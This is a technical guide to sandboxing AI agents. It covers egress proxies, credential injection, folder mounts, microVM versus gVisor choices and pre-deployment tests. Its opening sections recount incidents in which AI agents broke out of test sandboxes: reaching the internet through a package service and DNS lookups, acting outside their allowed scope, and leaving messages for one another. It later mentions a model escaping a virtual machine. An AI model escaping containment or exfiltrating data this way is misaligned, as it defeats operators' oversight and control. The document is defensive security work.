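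OpenAI (2026) reported that a misconfiguration at Irregular had also let its models reach the internet. It described a different problem at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which had deliberately given agents internet access to download tools. AISI told the agents which networks they could attack, but not how they could use the internet. AISI found 19 events outside the intended scope, two of them involving an OpenAI model. It detected unusual data transfers three days after the test began and contained the activity within about an hour. Clearer instructions might have helped, but limiting the connection to approved download sites wouldn't have relied on the agents to follow instructions.

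In July, OpenAI's own tests led to a more serious incident, which affected the AI platform Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that sandboxes without internet access could still use an internal service that supplied software packages. That service had internet access, and previously unknown flaws in it let the agents get out. Agents that were supposed to work separately could also leave messages for one another there.

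OpenAI had tested this sandbox, but a permitted service is part of the boundary and needs the same protection. OpenAI has since added controls meant to stop an attacker who takes over one service from reaching the internet through it. A smaller operator could serve the same purpose with a read-only store of approved packages that has no internet connection, although someone has to keep it up to date.

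The next gap was in OpenAI's filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that OpenAI had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet. A DNS lookup can carry data, so a sandbox that can look up any name isn't really offline. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers. The training run also failed to stop automatically. Staff stopped it about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

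### Start with the network closed

The safest default is to block all outgoing traffic and allow only what the task needs. Not every service starts this way, so customers should check the default before running their first agent. Chalk, a company that hosts sandboxes, leaves outgoing traffic unrestricted by default and advises customers to restrict it for production work, according to its *Workload Identity Federation* documentation. Azure Container Apps Sandboxes block outgoing traffic unless the customer has approved the destination, according to InfoQ's *Run Untrusted AI Agent Code Safely with Azure Container Apps Sandboxes*. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) explains that setting a list of allowed hosts blocks everything else.

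The rules can also change during a task. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) gives an example of a sandbox that can reach two sites while it downloads code and packages, then loses web access before further work begins. The new rules apply without a restart, even to connections that are already open. Installing a package can run code from strangers, so it makes sense to add the sales spreadsheet only after web access has been removed.

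### Put the proxy outside the guest

An agent with root in the guest can turn off a firewall there, so it's safer to enforce network rules in a proxy outside the guest and leave no route around it.

Ghosh (2026), in *Tracekit Box*, describes an open-source sandbox built this way around Firecracker. Its microVM has no network card. When the spreadsheet script requests an exchange rate from an approved site, the request goes through these steps:

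1. A small program in the guest passes the request to a proxy on the host over vsock, Firecracker's direct connection between guest and host.
2. The proxy looks up the site's address. It refuses private addresses and those of cloud metadata services, even if the operator has put them on the allowlist.
3. A separate program called the signer applies its own rules and signs a record of its decision. The agent can't reach this program.
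4. The proxy connects to the address it has checked. For an encrypted connection, it also checks that the site name in the opening message matches the one the script requested.

The guest never looks up a name itself, so this design closes gaps like the one in OpenAI's DNS filtering. For a site that isn't on the list, the proxy looks up the name only after the signer and a person on the host have both approved the connection. The person has two minutes to respond, and the proxy limits how many requests can be waiting, which should make it harder for an agent to wear people down with prompts.

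Cloudflare runs its proxy on the same machine as the sandbox but outside the virtual machine. To read encrypted web traffic, the proxy needs a certificate that the sandbox trusts, so Cloudflare creates a separate certificate authority for each sandbox and keeps its private key outside the sandbox. The customer can then write rules about requests, such as allowing only GET requests, which normally fetch data without changing it. A GET-only rule prevents most unwanted changes to a website, but a script can still leak data by putting it in the address it requests. Cloudflare calls the added delay extremely minimal but gives no figure.

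### Add credentials at the proxy

An agent that can read a credential can also send it to someone else, and credentials tend to spread if nobody controls where they go. An audit at the healthcare company in *Caging the Agents* found its agents' credentials in start-up scripts, in configuration files that any user could read, and in workspace files. The company later moved them into a proxy.

Cloudflare compares three ways to let an agent use a protected service:

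| Method | What the sandbox holds | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| API token | The key itself | Anyone who copies it can use it until it expires |
| Identity token | Proof of which workload it is, which it exchanges for a short-lived key | Many services don't accept it |
| Proxy that adds the key | Nothing secret | The proxy has to intercept and understand the traffic |

Cloudflare's sandboxes use the third method. The proxy can add a different key for each sandbox, and an operator can replace a key without changing the sandboxes that use it.

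In Tracekit Box, the guest holds a placeholder instead of each real key, so programs that need a key to start still work. The operator ties each real key to exact host names and one header, and the proxy replaces the placeholder with the key only there. If the placeholder appears elsewhere in traffic that the proxy reads, the proxy blocks the request. It also removes the real key from replies, in case a website repeats it.

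Keeping the operator's key out of the guest doesn't stop an agent from using an outsider's key, as in the Cowork leak. Ghosh writes that Tracekit Box controls which hosts an agent may contact but not what it sends them, and he describes no check for unfamiliar keys. Cloudflare's example code happens to do better because it overwrites whatever the sandbox put in the login header, so the request goes out under the operator's account. That wouldn't help if the service also accepted keys in another header. The operator has to find out how each service identifies its users and reject all credentials except the session's own.

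Credential proxies have had little independent testing. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) tested one platform in September. The platform passed all five checks that it added credentials only for the right host, and both checks that code in the sandbox couldn't see them. The tests included a request that was supposed to work, which ruled out the sandbox passing only because it had no network. But seven checks are too few to cover the many ways a key might leak.

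### Share only the folders the task needs

A mounted folder is another route through the boundary. For the spreadsheet task, the operator could mount a read-only folder containing only the sales file and give the agent a separate, empty folder for its charts. A careless or compromised agent could then spoil its own output but not the original figures. It could still read those figures, so network rules are still needed to limit where it can send them.

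Cowork's option to allow writing but not deleting suits a folder where the agent adds files over time. Companies can also limit the folders employees may share, which prevents someone from mounting a whole home directory to save time.

Tracekit Box gives the agent a copy of the project instead of mounting the original. It leaves out the version history and files that commonly hold credentials, such as `.env` files and SSH keys. It will not start if any other file in the workspace contains a key the operator has told it to protect. The agent's changes go into a separate layer, so the original stays intact until someone accepts them.

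### Check files before the host uses them

An agent can affect the host through the files it leaves behind. If it edits a build script and the developer later runs the build on a laptop, the script runs outside the sandbox with all the developer's permissions. Hidden instructions can also persist in a shared folder, where the agent reads them again at the start of the next session.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* deals with this by placing a gateway between the agent and the project's central repository, so the agent's changes don't go there directly.

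Tracekit Box returns the agent's work as a patch, which lists the changes to each file. Before writing anything, the host checks every file in the patch with the signer. Files that can make the host run something automatically, such as instructions for GitHub's build servers or an editor's task settings, need explicit permission. The host also checks that nobody has changed the originals in the meantime. If writing fails partway through, the host reports which files it has written but doesn't undo the changes.

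The signer applies fixed rules and can't check whether a change is correct, so a person still needs to read the patch. Ghosh also recommends splitting automated work into three jobs. The first runs the agent in the sandbox with its model key. The second tests the resulting code without any secrets. The third can change the repository but runs none of its code.

### How much testing has Tracekit Box had?

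In October 2026, Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks on a real KVM host, including checks that the guest had no network card, that the proxy refused a cloud metadata address, and that a key reached only its intended header. The run took 28.5 seconds, including downloading and booting the system image. Ghosh didn't separately measure start-up time or the delay the proxy adds to each connection.

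Fuzzing revealed more, with fifteen fuzzing programs finding nine flaws in the parts that handle untrusted data. All have since been fixed. Six were in the network proxy, and the worst could have sent a real key to the wrong website while the signed record showed the right one. As with Cowork, a custom-built proxy was the weak part. Tracekit Box adds about 25,600 lines of new code around Firecracker, and an operator has to trust much of it.

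Tracekit Box doesn't yet use Firecracker's jailer. It supports only web traffic, and by default its proxy can't read encrypted requests to sites that have no key attached. Nobody has published a test in which a capable agent tried to escape. For now, it is more useful as a detailed design to learn from than as a proven product for running strangers' code.

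## Which isolation should one choose?

Eight questions help an operator choose between a microVM, gVisor and Hyper-V. They leave out network rules, limited folders and protected credentials, because every sandbox needs those. The early questions rule options out and the later ones mostly affect cost, so asking them in this order saves time.

1. Who shares the host? If strangers' code runs beside anyone else's work, an ordinary container is too weak, because one kernel flaw exposes everybody on the machine. A developer with a personal agent on a laptop can reasonably start with a process sandbox.
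2. How capable is the attacker? A stranger who uploads a program may be trying to escape, and so may a model with strong hacking skills. Both call for a VMM with few devices and often for a separate host. An operator should settle this before considering price.
3. Must the guest be Windows? Neither Firecracker nor gVisor can run it, so the answer is usually Hyper-V.
4. Does the sandbox need a GPU? Firecracker has no supported way to provide one. That leaves gVisor, or a larger VMM with passthrough.
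5. Is hardware virtualisation available? If a Linux host has no `/dev/kvm` file, KVM usually can't run there. The operator then needs gVisor, a different type of machine, or a provider that creates the virtual machines itself. sjramblings dates nested virtualisation on EC2 to 12 February 2026, so older guides that require bare metal on AWS are out of date.
6. How many system calls does the work make? If gVisor and a microVM are both still possible, this helps show which will be faster. Linux's `strace` tool can count the calls in a typical task.
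7. How long must state last? A five-minute task can start clean every time, but an agent that returns to a project for days needs a disk that outlasts the session. Fly.io's Sprites have one and come online in one to twelve seconds, according to Techzine's *Fly.io puts AI agents in VMs, not containers*. Anything harmful that an attacker leaves on the disk also survives, so it helps that users can restore a Sprite to an earlier checkpoint.
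8. Who will patch and operate the stack? By this point the operator knows what there is to maintain. If nobody can install an urgent kernel fix on a Saturday, the company should rent.

The choice depends partly on where the code comes from. The newsletter article *AI agent sandboxing in 2026* (manveerc, 2026) accepts containers for code that a company's own engineers wrote and tested. It recommends gVisor or microVMs for model-written code, and microVMs for programs that users upload. But a prompt injection can make a model write an attacker's code, so an agent that reads outside files should be treated more like a user-uploaded program, even if the scripts it usually writes are ordinary.

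### Strong attackers and dedicated hosts

Trail of Bits advises treating an agent with strong hacking skills as an advanced persistent threat, the security industry's term for a skilled attacker who keeps trying over a long period. An operator should therefore assume that the isolation boundary may fail and decide in advance what the agent could reach if it does.

This is the main reason to give each trust domain its own physical host. A trust domain is a group of sandboxes that could read one another's data without harming anyone, such as all the agents that belong to one customer. The sandboxes run under a minimal VMM like Firecracker, on a machine that runs no workloads and holds no credentials from outside the group. An attacker who escapes a sandbox then gets only that customer's work.

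Edera's *Minimal Is No Longer Enough* argues that AI will explore even a minimal VMM's code faster than people can audit and patch it. Edera sells a competing product, and the Firecracker flaw it cites is weak evidence for such a broad claim. But if the claim is even partly right, dedicated hosts become more valuable, because they limit the damage from flaws that nobody has found yet.

### One cloud instance per sandbox

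An operator can get part of this protection more cheaply by giving each sandbox its own rented virtual machine, which AWS calls an instance. Before Firecracker, AWS Lambda did something similar, using dedicated EC2 instances for each customer.

Trickest's *Why We Built a Slower Sandbox* argues for giving every sandbox its own EC2 instance. Trickest, a security company, runs each sandbox as a container, with no other Trickest sandbox on the same instance. An attacker who escapes from the container and takes over the instance's kernel therefore has no other Trickest sandbox to attack there. Trickest terminates the instance after use and never reuses it. To reach a neighbour by breaking the isolation, an attacker would have to get through EC2's hypervisor, which AWS maintains.

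The main drawback is start-up time. Trickest says an instance takes seconds to start, compared with 150 to 500 milliseconds for Firecracker and about 100 for gVisor. It hides most of the wait by keeping a warm pool of blank instances, but the pool has to be large. If an instance takes ten seconds to start, a service that needs eight new sandboxes a second would have an average of 80 instances starting at any moment, compared with one Firecracker guest.

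For one user without a prepared instance, those ten seconds would double the length of a ten-second script but add less than 0.3% to an hour-long job. The design therefore suits long, risky jobs much better than short calculations.

Contrary to Trickest's claim, a sandbox can start in tens of milliseconds without sharing a kernel. Hyperlight can create a virtual machine that quickly, and boxd, which rents out virtual machines, advertises boots in under 10 milliseconds, although that is a vendor's figure. A better argument for separate instances is that the cloud provider patches the hypervisor that separates them. Trickest acknowledges that instances can share physical hardware, and that credentials, network access and control systems need their own protection. A customer worried about shared hardware needs a dedicated host.

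### Is it worth running gVisor inside a virtual machine?

Many operators already do this by running gVisor on rented cloud machines. An attacker then has to get through gVisor, the rented machine's kernel and the provider's hypervisor to reach the physical server.

As with nested microVMs, the provider's hypervisor separates an operator's customers from each other only if each customer has its own rented machine. If twenty share one, an attacker who gets through gVisor and that machine's kernel can reach all twenty. The operator can run the same software in both arrangements, so "gVisor inside a VM" doesn't fully describe a product's security.

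Combining isolation layers is most useful when they are unlikely to share a flaw. gVisor's Go kernel and a hypervisor have little code in common. A microVM nested inside another virtual machine may depend on KVM twice, which gVisor with systrap avoids.

The drawbacks are slower system calls, gVisor's compatibility gaps, and a second product to patch and investigate whenever a build fails. Still, this year's escape from a virtual machine seems a good reason to add gVisor. It also makes the subtitle of Unikraft's *The Mighty (micro)Virtual Machine*, which calls the microVM "the only isolation primitive that actually isolates", seem overstated. For short scripts from strangers, the extra layer adds little overhead and is probably worth having. Trickest, for example, could use gVisor in place of its ordinary containers. For an agent that compiles software all day, separate machines are probably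 a better use of the money.

### Should a company rent or operate its own?

Firecracker and gVisor are free, but a company that runs them as a service needs a lot of other software around them. It has to deliver disk images, and if 1,000 hosts each fetch a 5 GB image at once, the image store has to send 5 TB. Networking can also slow start-up. manveerc cites research in which setting up network connections became the main delay at around 400 simultaneous starts and increased start-up time by as much as 263%. That would lengthen a 125-millisecond boot to about 454 milliseconds, not the several seconds that manveerc suggests.

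Staff often cost more than servers. Suppose a company pays two engineers a total of $400,000 a year to maintain its own system, and its servers cost half as much as a hosted service for the same work. The company saves money only if the hosted service would cost more than $800,000 a year.

The company also becomes responsible for security fixes. AWS patched Firecracker's PCI flaw, quickly according to Edera, but anyone running a separate copy with PCI enabled still had to see the advisory and install the update.

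Large customers may also ask for a security certification such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001. In a newsletter, manveerc estimates that a company with a self-built system needs 12 to 18 months to get one. The estimate is rough, but a company that has promised certification by next quarter should take it seriously.

There are still good reasons to self-host the sandbox. The law or a contract may require the data to stay on particular servers. The files may be so large that sending them to a remote sandbox for every task is slow and expensive. Or the agent may need a kernel or device that no service offers.

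Some arrangements divide the work. With Claude Managed Agents on Lambda MicroVMs, AWS maintains the isolation boundary while the customer controls the software and network access. manveerc says Northflank can run its platform in a customer's own cloud account. A company that already operates Kubernetes can use Agent Sandbox, which includes warm pools, but the company still has to maintain the cluster. For a company without these needs, renting is the better default.

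### Five cases

| Work | First choice | Runner-up | What would reverse the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis for many customers | A hosted microVM for each session | gVisor | The files have to stay in a cluster the company runs |
| Thousands of short training or evaluation runs | gVisor on ordinary rented machines | MicroVMs started from snapshots | The runs test hacking skills |
| A coding agent that builds containers | A microVM with its own Docker daemon | gVisor with Docker's extra settings | The available machines lack hardware virtualisation |
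| An agent using a Windows application | A full Hyper-V virtual machine | A Hyper-V-isolated Windows container | The application can run without a desktop |
| GPU work for several customers | A virtual machine with a whole GPU for each customer | gVisor | The jobs are small and all belong to one customer |

In the first case, the spreadsheet service, customers are strangers to one another, and any of their files could contain a prompt injection. A script that totals sales makes too few system calls for gVisor's overhead to affect the choice. A hosted microVM is the best option because the provider patches the host and can suspend the session while the user reads the answer. AWS (2026) recommends a separate microVM for each user or job. gVisor is a close second, and Anthropic uses it for much the same work. On the spreadsheet company's own cluster, gVisor would be simpler because it runs on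 ordinary machines.

A company training a model with reinforcement learning may need thousands of sandboxes at once, because the model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Amplify Partners, an investment firm, says this often strains infrastructure more than ordinary coding agents do. Since all the sandboxes belong to one company, price matters more than leaks between them. gVisor runs on inexpensive rented machines, and Tencent already uses it this way on a huge scale. Google Cloud designed Agent Sandbox partly for these teams, with a Python library that lets researchers create sandboxes without managing the infrastructure.

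Snapshots make microVMs competitive here, but runs that resume with the same random seed may produce overly similar results, which would make a benchmark seem more precise than it is. If the tasks require the model to attack computer systems, price should not be the main concern, and Firecracker on dedicated hosts with no route to the internet is a better choice.

A coding agent that builds containers needs broad control over its guest. According to boxd, code in one of its virtual machines can run Docker and load kernel modules. Not every microVM product allows this. theburningmonk (2026) compares Lambda MicroVMs with AgentCore Runtime, another AWS service for running agents. Both use Firecracker, but AgentCore Runtime puts the customer's container in a microVM and restricts what it can do there. Lambda MicroVMs gives the customer the whole virtual machine, so it suits this agent better.

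Developers who use Docker Sandboxes on a laptop can move their work to a Docker-hosted version with the same commands, according to InfoQ's *Docker Cloud Sandboxes Provide a Consistent Sandbox Abstraction across Laptop and Cloud* (2026). A team that chooses Kata instead should check its settings, because Kata uses QEMU by default, according to Edera, and QEMU was the VMM in the virtual machine that GPT-5.6-Cyber escaped.

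**The Windows case** has fewer options, because an accounting program with windows and buttons needs a full virtual machine. Windows 365 for Agents is the easiest way to rent one. If the program needs a USB licence key or a database in the office, the company may have to run its own Hyper-V server. The agent also needs a virtual display, which adds attack surface, so the operator should limit each session's length and reset the machine afterwards. If the program has a command-line version, it can run in a Hyper-V-isolated container, which is smaller and needs no display.

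An agent that trains small image-recognition models for several customers is one of the few that need a GPU in the sandbox. With passthrough, a virtual machine can use a GPU at close to normal speed, according to LinuxInsider's *Edera Is Closing the GPU Security Gap for Autonomous AI*. Renting a GPU machine for each customer leaves the difficult parts of the setup to the cloud provider and keeps the graphics driver inside the guest.

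Dedicating a whole GPU to a job that needs it for two minutes is wasteful. If one customer has many such jobs, the jobs can share a GPU under gVisor, but they may slow each other down. manveerc cites research that found delays of 55 to 145% when different users' work shared a GPU without hardware partitioning. Some NVIDIA GPUs reduce this problem with a feature called MIG, which divides the GPU into separate parts. Isolation has had much less public testing on GPUs than on ordinary processors, so this is the least certain of the five choices.

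### What should an operator test before deployment?

Operators should first check that the sandbox is on. GitLab, a software-development platform, says that if an agent job can't start its sandbox, by default it runs normally without one and writes a warning in the log. Since version 19.6, an administrator can make such jobs fail instead. This setting still depends on finding the sandbox program inside the job's container, and a project can supply its own container image. Operators of any system should test this once by disabling the sandbox and confirming that the agent refuses to start.

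**Compatibility.** The test should run the agent's real tasks several times each, in both an ordinary container and the sandbox, because some builds fail at random and a single run can't distinguish those failures from ones the sandbox causes. If 300 representative tasks finish without a sandbox failure, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. This follows from the rule of three, which divides three by the number of tests to give an upper limit with about 95% confidence.

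To test load, the operator should start as many sandboxes at once as the busiest minute will require, with full-size images and the real network rules. The operator should measure the slowest 1% of starts as well as the average, because users complain about the slowest ones. All the sandboxes should then do memory-heavy work at the same time, since a host that has enough memory for idle guests may run out when they become busy.

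A team can measure its **patch time** by treating an ordinary kernel update as urgent and timing it from release until the last host is running it. If a host can't restart until its sessions end, an eight-hour session can delay a fix by eight hours, so the team needs to decide beforehand when it would cut users off. Snapshots also need replacing, because each one contains the guest kernel that was running when the service saved it. After updating the guest's disk image, the team has to build a new snapshot and discard any sandboxes waiting in the warm pool.

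**Outbound rules.** GitLab recommends testing these with a job that prints evidence of what it could reach. A script for this should run as root inside the sandbox and try the following:

| Attempt | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Contact an approved site | Works (if not, the failures below prove nothing) |
| Contact an unapproved site by name, then by numeric address | Fails |
| Look up a domain name that isn't on the list | Fails |
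| Contact the cloud metadata service | Fails |
| Contact another customer's sandbox | Fails |
| Use an approved service with a test key from another account | Fails |

The operator should also look for exceptions that the supplier has built in. GitLab's sandbox always allows four destinations, whatever the customer's list contains.

The same script should try to open files outside the shared folders. Trickest describes how researchers with root inside Cowork's local virtual machine reached files on the Mac through a writable shared folder, without attacking the hypervisor. These tests are worth repeating after every change to the network rules, the shared folders or the sandbox software.
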